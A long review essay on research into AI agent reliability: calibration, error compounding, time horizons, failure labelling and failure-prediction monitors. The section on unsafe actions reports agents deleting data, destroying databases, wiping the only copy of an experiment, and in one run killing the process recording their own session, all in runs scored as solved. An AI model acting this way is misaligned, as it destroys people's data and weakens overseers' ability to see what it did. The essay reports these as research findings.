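Rabanser and colleagues injected timeouts, server errors and similar faults into 20% of tool calls. Twelve of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or more, including the least accurate one, which scored 1.00. These high scores may be due more to the test than to the agents. In the published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About a tenth of the faults would remain after these retries, so the agent would see an error on roughly 2% of calls.

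Calibration measures whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate. After each run, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. It is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates 80, and likewise at other levels. Calibration scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.93, and recent models did better. An agent can be well calibrated without being able to tell which of its runs failed, so Rabanser and colleagues also measure AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The most accurate agent, which succeeded on 80.0% of tasks, scored 0.54, so its confidence would be almost no help to someone deciding which results to check.

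### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rising accuracy. They measure reliability with an index that averages scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out of the index because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

Accuracy rises from 16.7% to 80.0% between the least and most accurate agents on the tracker, while the reliability index rises from 0.69 to 0.85. These scales are not comparable, because a very weak agent can score well on the index by failing consistently and by failing just as often when its tools work as when they don't. The gap from perfect accuracy shrinks by 76% and the gap from perfect reliability by 52%, so reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw figures. Across the 15 agents,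 the correlation between accuracy and the index is about 0.92.

Even that relationship is partly a result of how the index is calculated. Between the same two agents, predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.81, while consistency and robustness rise by only 0.05 each. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result, so an agent that is always 100% confident gets a score equal to its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence on the airline tasks. For overconfident agents, better accuracy raises the reliability index even if they are no better at judging their own work.

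Outcome consistency is better evidence, but it can fall as agents improve. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 and the four most accurate scored between 0.81 and 0.87, but the agents with accuracy between 44% and 53% scored only 0.55 to 0.73. An agent becomes less consistent when it goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, even though it has improved. Consistency should therefore lag somewhat behind accuracy while agents are still learning to do the tasks.

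Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because agents with equal accuracy can differ a great deal in reliability, though they accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable. Their data support this. Two agents on the tracker have accuracies of 50.3% and 52.8%, but their outcome consistency is 0.55 and 0.73. The less consistent agent scores higher on the reliability index, 0.80 against 0.73, because it does better on robustness and predictability, so anyone choosing an agent should look at the separate metrics.

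The team calls its findings tentative in *New Paper*, a blog post about the research. It argues that unpredictable errors would stop mattering in high-stakes work only at accuracies of 99.9% to 99.999%. According to a summary of the post, 4o4-ai's *new paper towards a science of ai agent reliability*, a straight-line projection of the current trend would take reliability to 100% in three years. The team doubts this projection because it expects each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

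The results also depend on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency score of 0.61 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.84 on the other. All these scores may overstate the agents' consistency, because Rabanser and colleagues turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed. Small differences in how the hardware rounds and orders its calculations still made runs diverge.

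### Telling a bad run from a hard task

If an agent sometimes solves a task and sometimes fails it, comparing the successful and failed runs should show what went wrong. Lee does this for the 22.5% of Toolathlon pairings of a model and a task that had mixed results. Since the model and the task are the same within each pairing, neither can explain the difference.

For each task, Lee lists the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, and calls this list the canonical path. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with the list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the list. Adherence averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs of the same model on the same task. The difference was not clear in the first half of the run and became significant only at the three-quarter mark. After a call to a tool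 outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

Lee concludes that failed runs drift off course gradually and that no single early mistake decides them. Gradual drift is plausible, but the evidence does not rule out a decisive early mistake. The measure records only the names of tools, so an agent that opens the right spreadsheet and copies the wrong number from it still counts as on the path. Such a mistake early in a run could also lead the agent to try unusual tools later. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between runs could cause both the drift and the failure.

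*Capable but Unreliable* also proposes a monitor that would restart the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the three-quarter mark. Lee estimates that this would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody has tried it. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would stick to the path as well as successful ones do. There would also be no way to tell, during a live run, when it was three-quarters finished.

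Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, are much more sceptical about such monitors. Published systems that watch a run and predict its failure often report a high AUROC, between 0.85 and 0.94. But those figures mostly compare runs of different tasks, and a predictor can do well at that just by knowing which tasks are hard.

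In one example, the same agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs, and gives every attempt at the second task a higher risk of failure, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50 because it gives all ten attempts the same score. On a large collection of real runs, the equivalent predictor reached 0.945 overall and still 0.50 within a task.

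Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested actual monitors on repeated runs of the same task by the same model. One scored 0.507 after the first turn, and versions of another scored 0.49 to 0.52 after the first step. Readings of the model's internal activity did no better. Signs of failure became clearer later, at least for weaker models. On runs by three older Llama models, the score reached 0.598 after ten turns. In a separate comparison of 17 models, the weakest agent's failures were fairly easy to detect (0.832), but the monitors did no better than chance on the two strongest.

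They also replayed recorded runs and found that stopping the unpromising ones early did not save enough computing to solve more tasks. Under a fixed budget, choosing tasks by their estimated difficulty solved 17 to 49 more of 250 tasks than stopping runs early, and adding the monitor to this method brought no improvement. The monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 to help, but real early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. These were replays of old runs, so they don't show what would happen if a person or program corrected an agent instead of stopping it.

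Both studies support the view that most variation in results lies between tasks. In one of the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, differences between pairings of model and task accounted for about 70% of the variation. Astra's ShellBench figures imply about 63%, if the repeated runs were independent.

### What inconsistency says about the cause

When an agent solves a task in some runs but not others, its failures are not simply due to a lack of ability, because the same model succeeded with the same tools and instructions. Something differed between the runs, and a better-controlled run might have succeeded without a better model. By this reasoning, about a third of Astra's failures on ShellBench and about three-quarters of GPT-5.4's on ThinkingBox-Bench were on tasks the agent could do. The second figure needs some caution, since one success in twenty attempts may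 be luck.

A task that an agent always fails is harder to interpret. The agent may be unable to do it, the task or its grader may be broken, or the agent may have a bad habit, such as leaving out the list of files in ShellBench's restaurant task. Some failures also disappear with a hint, as most of Claude Haiku 4.5's did on AutomationBench. Consistent failures can therefore be as easy to fix as inconsistent ones, and sometimes easier, because a rule can target a mistake that the agent makes every time.

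This evidence shows that many of the failures were avoidable, but not that a lack of oversight caused them. For strong agents, the first few steps of a failed run look much like those of a successful one. A checkpoint that examines specific work, such as the recipient of a payment or the contents of a booking, is therefore more likely to help than one that tries to predict the run's outcome.

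## Why longer tasks fail more often

Every extra step gives an agent another chance to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of how the other steps went, and a task needs *n* steps that must all be right, then

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 50-step task about 61% of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. If it gets 95% of its steps right, it will finish even a 20-step task only about 36% of the time.

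Small improvements compound in the same way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps, *H*, at which the success rate falls to *s*:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If a task requires every step to succeed and errors are independent, an agent that is 99% accurate on each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the task ten times as long at the same success rate. As a result, scores on short tests can seem to level off while the length of tasks agents can complete is still growing rapidly.

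The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake stays the same throughout the run and that the agent never repairs one, but neither assumption is quite true of real agents.

### The half-life model

Counting steps is an awkward way to compare different tasks, because a click and a difficult decision each count as one step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human working time instead. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, the best model in March 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes.

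Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the compounding formula explains these results. Its continuous form is the one that describes radioactive decay:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here *S(t)* is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *T50* is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

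The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is 19 minutes. METR measured 15, and Ord attributes the difference to noise in the data. By the same formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 90% reliable on tasks of about 9 minutes and 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

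Ord drew the decay curve over METR's results for six models and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. The decay curve fitted better for some models and worse for others, and Ord left a formal statistical comparison to later work.

The decay curve does not fit people well. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant half-life, their success rate would fall below 1% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. (Ord predicts 6.25% because he halves the rate each time the task length doubles, rather than every 1.5 hours, so his figure understates the mismatch.) People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, but Ord also points out that the data combine people of different ability, which by itself would flatten the curve.

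### Do agents become less likely to fail as they go?

Ord later gave up the hypothesis, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment for a run that has not failed yet. The revision followed an analysis that added one parameter, *κ*, to the formula:

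S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

This is the half-life model when κ is 1. If κ is lower, the success rate falls more slowly on long tasks, as though the hazard declined during the run. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. A κ of 0.8 would put the 80% horizon at 24% of the 50% horizon, almost exactly what METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, the agent would then succeed 12% of the time, instead of the 6% predicted by the half-life model.

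Zhao shows, however, that such curves can't be used to tell whether the hazard declines within a task. Suppose that the hazard on every task is constant, and that an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of all one-hour tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, for an average of 50%. On two-hour tasks of the same two kinds, its chances are 81% and 1%, for an average of 41%, while the half-life model predicts 25%. The average falls slowly because the agent keeps succeeding on the easy tasks, even though the hazard never declines during a run. Ord warns of this effect in a footnote to the original paper.

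Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of the same task will usually succeed together or fail together. Zhao reanalysed METR's data using how often runs of the same task agreed, and found no clear sign of a declining hazard for any model. The estimates pointed to a hazard that rises during the task for all five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, and for nine of ten in the newer one. But when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, this was true for three of the five and none of the ten.

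The evidence does not establish whether an agent's hazard rises, falls or stays constant as it works. The half-life model is a reasonable rough guide to how success rates fall as tasks get longer, at least on METR's tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens during a run.

### Mistakes that follow mistakes

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' runs step by step. The collection includes 565 runs in which agents repaired real software and 1,851 in which agents used a command line, labeled "computer use" in the paper. Each step is marked correct or incorrect. A step counts as incorrect if the agent committed to something that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution.

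If mistakes were independent, an agent would be equally likely to make one after a correct step and after a wrong one. The labels show a very different pattern:

| Kind of work | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Even the lower rates add up over a long run. The command-line runs average 33 steps. With a 5.3% chance of a mistake at each step until the first one occurs, the chance that a run of that length contains no mistake is

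0.947³³ ≈ 17%

About five in six such runs would contain at least one mistake, and an agent that could never recover would fail every run that contained one. Halving the error rate would still leave at least one mistake in 59% of runs. Recovery therefore matters a great deal on long tasks, whether the agent repairs its own mistake or something else catches it.

More of the real runs were free of wrong steps than this calculation suggests. Of the 1,851 command-line runs, 1,022 (55%) contained no wrong steps, although some of those still failed. The other 829 contained 6,257 wrong steps, an average of 7.5 each. The difference is partly because many runs are shorter than 33 steps, but mistakes also seem to be concentrated in certain runs.

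Rahman and colleagues describe errors as spreading from one step to the next, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce much the same figures as those in the table without any spreading. Suppose that an agent gets 2% of steps wrong in nine-tenths of its runs and 50% wrong in the rest, and that within each run one mistake doesn't make another more likely. Across all runs, a mistake would follow 4.6% of correct steps and 37% of wrong ones, and about 46% of 33-step runs would contain no mistake. These numbers are close to the real ones.

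Some of the dependence is surely real. An agent that has deleted a file it needs will have trouble with the next step, and one that is stuck may repeat the same failed command many times. Rahman and colleagues count such repetition as a mistake, so a single problem can produce a long series of wrong steps. But the rise from 5.3% to 58.1% does not measure how much damage one mistake does. To measure that, researchers have to introduce mistakes deliberately.

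### An experiment with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues did so with a simple task. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt included the plan and all the necessary information, so only the execution could go wrong.

"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model's chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. It happened sooner because accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

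This could have happened just because the context was getting longer, or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share of errors in them, and compared accuracy on turn 100. The model did worse when the history contained more errors. They scored only whether the model had added the right number to the previous total, so an old error in the total did not automatically make the new answer wrong.

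Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and another wrong answer is a plausible continuation of a record full of wrong answers. Several models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but even these large models got worse as the share of errors in it rose.

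The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they had been trained to reach correct answers, not just to continue text. It may also have helped that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they worked through each turn afresh. For models that did not reason, removing earlier turns from the context also helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

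Most current agents reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be less of a problem for them than it was for these models. The experiment also covers only the effect of reading a wrong number in the history. An agent's mistake may also have overwritten a spreadsheet or sent an email to the wrong person.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Even very large models failed to reliably add more than about six numbers without it. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could do 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

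That is hundreds of times lower than the 3.0% and 5.3% in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, some of which also used GPT-5. A step in those runs involves much more than adding a number, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, a difference this large suggests that carrying out a known procedure is not the main difficulty in real tasks. Agents more often have to work out what to do from incomplete information, in an environment that may not behave as they expect. Sinha and colleagues accept that success on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient.

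### The same steps inside a longer task

The compounding formula also assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task. Zhao tested this with a chain of calculations, in which each result feeds into the next:

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

Adding steps to the end of a task made the earlier steps harder for Qwen3-8B, which was tested with reasoning switched on. The model attempted 100 chains of steps, eight times each, in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

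In further runs, Zhao measured failures in steps 19 to 24, counting only runs that had been correct before step 19. The failure rate was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, showed the same problem on longer chains. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps.

The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the lists added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads), a tiny fraction of what such models can accept.

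Zhao then gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The error rate fell back to roughly that of the short task. This suggests that checkpoints could help an agent if it worked in shorter stages and began each one from a verified result. But Zhao supplied the correct result, whereas an office task would need some way to check the work so far. The experiment also doesn't show whether the improvement came from the shorter lists or from clearing away the model's earlier reasoning, and it tested a chain of sums rather than an agent task.

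### HORIZON

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthened tasks that are closer to real agent work. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. It measures a task's length by the fewest useful actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't make the task count as longer. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

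The team made tasks longer either by inserting necessary steps, such as additional permission checks, or by joining several tasks together. Across 3,132 runs, agents succeeded 36.3% of the time. Success often held up for slight increases in length and then dropped sharply. Web tasks collapsed early, while tasks on operating systems and databases held up for longer. The robot tasks show how steep the decline could be:

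| Length of robot task | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Second level | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Third level | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

Longer tasks failed more often than simple compounding would predict. If a longer task were just several of the shortest ones in a row, GPT-5-mini would complete two in a row 86% of the time and four in a row 74% of the time. Joining tasks must have created new difficulties. In one failed run, the agent sent a robot arm to pick up a second cube while its gripper was still holding the first.

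But the problem is probably less severe for ordinary agents than it was in the robot tests. There, the model had to write its whole plan before seeing the result of any action, so it could not recover from mistakes.

The choice of starting tasks may also have exaggerated the first drop on websites and operating systems. Wang, Bai and colleagues began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly in a baseline run. Since agents often get different results on repeated attempts, some of those successes were probably lucky. The success rate would then have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even if the tasks had stayed the same length.

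### What went wrong in the longer tasks

A judge model sorted the 1,995 failed runs into seven categories:

- **Planning error:** the agent chose the wrong steps, left some out or put them in the wrong order.
- **Memory limitation:** information from earlier in the run no longer fitted in the context.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent stopped following an instruction that was still in the context.
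- **Instruction failure:** the request was unclear, or the agent misunderstood it.
- **Environment failure:** the agent did not notice what had happened on the page or computer.
- **False assumption:** the agent relied on something it had not checked.
- **History error accumulation:** the agent kept building on an earlier mistake.

Planning errors were the most common problem for both models, accounting for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Wang, Bai and colleagues also name memory limitation and catastrophic forgetting as major causes of failure on long tasks, but their figures only partly support this. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. Claude's failures more often involved the environment (32.5%) or the instructions (16.5%). Catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together accounted for only 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's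 failures and 4.4% of Claude's.

The published figures are inconsistent. In the main results, memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together account for 27.5% of failures, but the figures for the two models imply about 15%. The failures are also broken down by model and type of work, not by task length, so the figures don't show that memory problems become more common as tasks get longer.

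History error accumulation accounted for 0.1% of failures on operating systems and none elsewhere. This seems to contradict the long series of wrong steps that Rahman and colleagues found. The most likely explanation is that the studies label failures differently. If a bad plan leads to ten further mistakes, the judge can record the whole run as a planning error.

It is uncertain how far these labels can be trusted. Wang, Bai and colleagues compared the judge with one human expert on 40 failed runs and report an agreement of 0.84 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two human experts who labelled 40 runs agreed less with each other, at 0.61. If experts often disagree about the category, close agreement with one of them does not show that the judge is right. Forty runs are also too few to test the judge on the rarer categories.

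The models are also old. According to the text, they are GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, but one caption lists the even older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the same results.

### Are better models enough?

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem, and that agents need better planning, better memory and checks on their plans during the run. One of their reasons is that the two models' scores converged on the longest tasks, but scores have to converge when both models fail nearly everything. They also compared only two models of about the same age, which is weak evidence of how a much stronger model would perform. If anything, the difference in memory failures suggests that changing the model can almost remove one kind of failure.

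METR's measurements are a better test because they follow many generations of models. The best 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By January 2026, it had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5, according to AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

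METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. In 2025 it estimated a doubling time of seven months, which would have brought the best horizon to only about 7 hours by November 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on an earlier METR update, described tenfold annual growth and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet.

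The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that new tasks were needed because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. Tasks that short can't accurately measure a horizon of more than a day.

This growth shows that long tasks are not a fixed barrier to agents built on better models. It does not prove that model size alone was responsible, because newer models also differ in their training, their harnesses, and how much they reason before acting. Wang, Bai and colleagues could therefore be right that size is not enough. But their results from 2025 models are a poor guide to the length of task an agent can complete now.

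Even an agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. Under the half-life model, it would be 80% reliable on tasks of nearly 9 hours but 99% reliable only on tasks of about 24 minutes. With a κ of 0.8, the 99% horizon would be about 8 minutes. METR did not measure these figures, which extrapolate far from both models, but they show how quickly the manageable task length shrinks when a user can't tolerate many failures.

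Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the original ones had answers that a program could score, involved no other agents and set few limits on resources. Office work is often different. The half-life model predicts that Claude Opus 4.5, with its horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, would succeed on about 80% of tasks that take 1.6 hours, the median length in OSWorld 2.0. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the tasks in that benchmark. Strict grading explains some of the gap, but agents in OSWorld 2.0 also missed incoming messages and guessed instead of asking the user, mistakes that METR's original tasks gave them little chance to make.

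## Where failed runs first go wrong

The most visible mistake in a failed run often comes late. In the run with the renamed account, the trouble began when the agent edited the user directory, before the more noticeable 81 turns of waiting. Researchers therefore read whole trajectories to find out why agents fail, and mark the step where each run first went wrong.

### How researchers label a run

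Rahman and colleagues had two people independently read each of their 2,518 runs and mark the earliest wrong step, if there was one. A third person settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. Opening a file to read it couldn't count as a mistake, and neither could the computer's response.

The team measured agreement on the kappa scale, using Cohen's formula:

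κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The annotators' kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contains a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. About 45% of the runs contain a marked mistake, and two people who each flagged 45% of runs at random would agree on about half of them (0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.505). A kappa of 0.77 therefore means that the annotators agreed on about 89% of runs.

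Both figures may be slightly inflated because, for the science runs at least, the annotators also saw a model's suggestions. They were told to verify every step themselves, but two people who have read the same suggestion are more likely to give the same answer.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), whose paper *CodeTracer* is the source of many of these runs, instead worked backwards from the failure. They started with the failing test, found the step that had produced the error, and traced it back through earlier decisions until they reached one with no earlier error behind it. That decision is the originating error, and the later mistakes in the chain are its consequences. Two people independently labelled a 15% sample, again with a kappa of 0.73.

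Working backwards from a failure to find the first mistake depends on hindsight. Rahman and colleagues wanted to judge each step only on what the agent knew at the time, but they checked and standardised many of their step labels against those in earlier collections, so some hindsight from those earlier labels may have carried over.

Other teams label different steps. In *AgentRx* (2026), annotators mark every failure in a run, then choose the earliest one from which the agent never recovers. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators label every step that contributed to the failure. They count an agent's first fruitless search as exploration and only the repeats as mistakes.

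People agree less about where a run went wrong when the run is long, and less still about the kind of mistake. Three annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) agreed almost perfectly on the critical step in customer-service runs, with a kappa of 0.91. In software runs, kappa was 0.67 for the step and only 0.38 for the kind of error. Even these software figures exclude runs where no two annotators chose the same step.

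Models also disagree about where a run first went wrong. *ReCast* (2026) had three models vote on the step where the failure began in each of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed in 766 runs, just over half, and people had to decide 384 of the rest.

### Common mistakes and first mistakes

Once people had located the mistakes, Rahman and colleagues had a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sort 6,967 of them into ten families and 88 finer categories. It also judged whether each was a new error or a consequence of an earlier one. The mistakes come from the software and command-line runs. The five largest families were:

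| Family | Typical mistake | Share of all mistakes | New errors within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Invalid command, or repeating one that failed | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | An approach that can't achieve the goal | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning | False assumption, or wrong diagnosis of a bug | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | Assuming that a program is installed | 6.9% | 75% |
| Self-monitoring | Seeing trouble but not changing approach | 4.3% | 19% |

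Planning and reasoning errors make up 35% of all mistakes but 46% of first mistakes, while action errors make up 45% of all mistakes and 24% of first ones. Invalid and repeated commands therefore mostly result from earlier mistakes.

Action errors are so numerous that about 1,100 of them were new, compared with about 770 in planning and 520 in reasoning. Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that the most frequent kind of error is not the kind that causes failure is therefore a little too strong. An agent with faultless plans would still sometimes edit the wrong file or choose the wrong option.

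The mix of mistakes also changes during a run. New errors make up 58% of the mistakes in the first third and 39% in the last. Setup problems, such as a missing program, mostly come early. Near the end, agents more often check their work badly or declare it finished too soon.

A second model repeated the classification. Its labels agreed moderately with the first model's on the family of error (kappa 0.66) and on whether an error was new (0.64), but poorly on the exact category (0.30), so Rahman and colleagues rely on the families. That planning errors are common is much more certain than that "flawed strategy is the most common single mistake", because another judge might have put many of the same mistakes in a different category.

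### After the first mistake

In 69.5% of the runs with a marked mistake, the agent never solved the task. In 38.5% it never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong, and in 72.6% it carried on without correcting the mistake. Agents that noticed the mistake had usually just seen an error message. When no error was visible, agents caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three the "failure signature", but it occurred in only 13.7% of these runs. If the three were unrelated, they would coincide more often than that:

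0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726 ≈ 19%

Software and command-line agents had different kinds of problems. Agents repairing software overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained one. Agents on the command line usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of such runs. Within each kind of work, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to whether the agent recovered.

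Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. An agent can see from a failing software test that something is wrong, and from a passing one that the repair worked, even if it never works out where it went wrong. Command-line tasks often provide no such confirmation. This explanation is plausible, but nobody gave agents the same tasks with and without the tests. The command-line tasks may also have been harder for these models, and Rahman and colleagues describe the contrast as directional.

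The published counts also imply that, in software work, agents solved runs with a marked mistake almost as often as runs without one (72% compared with a little over 75%). The difference was much larger on the command line, where they solved 19% of runs with a marked mistake and about 50% of those without.

### Failures with no wrong step

In 588 runs, 43% of all the failures, the agent failed although the annotators had marked no step as wrong. Rahman and colleagues describe these as diffuse failures that build up gradually. Some probably did result from several weak decisions, but the labels show only that no single step met the definition of a mistake. The agent may have made reasonable choices without knowing enough to finish the task, the annotators may have missed a mistake, or the task's tests may have been faulty.

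Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% (83.5% in one caption) of failed software and command-line runs are silent, meaning that the last step is labelled correct. That share includes failed runs with no step labelled wrong, which count as silent automatically. Without them, it would be roughly 70% to 75%.

The 84.1% figure shows that looking only at the end of a run is a poor way to find out what went wrong. It doesn't measure the share of failures that would fool a user, because a run can end on a correct step and still be obviously unfinished. For example, an agent might run out of steps just after sensibly listing the contents of a folder.

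### Unsafe actions in solved runs

Rahman and colleagues searched all the runs for unsafe actions, including those scored as solved. A keyword search picked out candidates, and a model then read each run in full to decide whether the action was unsafe. It identified 65 unsafe actions, most often overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) or destroying databases (13). None was necessary for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent never acknowledged the risk.

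In one run that graders scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. In another run scored as solved, the agent killed the process that was recording its own session.

The two judge models found irreversible, destructive actions in only 3 to 14 solved runs, or about 0.3% to 1.2% of the total. Of the 65 unsafe actions, 54% were on steps that the annotators had labelled correct. The annotators were looking for steps that led away from a solution, and deleting someone else's data may lead directly to one. A check for steps that lead away from a solution would therefore miss many unsafe actions.

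### A second study of command-line work

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks by seven models in three harnesses. Of those runs, 1,184 failed. For each failure, annotators marked the first visible sign of trouble, the point after which the agent never got back on track, and the decisive error, meaning the one that determined the failure. They chose the decisive error in hindsight, and it was not always the first error in the run.

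The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Its decisive error came at about step 7, recovery became impossible around step 12, and the first visible sign of the problem appeared around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. It discovered the mistake at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project.

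There was often little time to step in. In 39% of failures, the run was past recovery as soon as the agent made the decisive error, although about a fifth of runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. "Past recovery" means only that the agent did not recover, since nobody restarted these runs to test whether it could have.

Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause of decisive errors (30.7%), followed by missing technical knowledge (24.0%) and neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%). In one case, an error message showed that the computer had no program called `sudo`, which grants administrator rights. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder and put the folder somewhere else.

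Zhao and colleagues classify 57.9% of the errors as epistemic, meaning that the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. They infer that agents misuse information more often than they lack ability. But this distinction is hard to maintain, because knowing which assumptions to check is itself an ability, and a better model might check more of them without any new supervision.

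Annotators agreed closely on causes, with a kappa of 0.83, and even more closely on timing. But Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the labels they reviewed, which probably increased their agreement.

The study by Zhao and colleagues also doesn't independently confirm the results from Rahman and colleagues, because 71.4% of its runs came from a collection by Li and colleagues that Rahman's team also used. Both teams put the median error in command-line work at step 7, as one would expect if they were largely reading the same runs.

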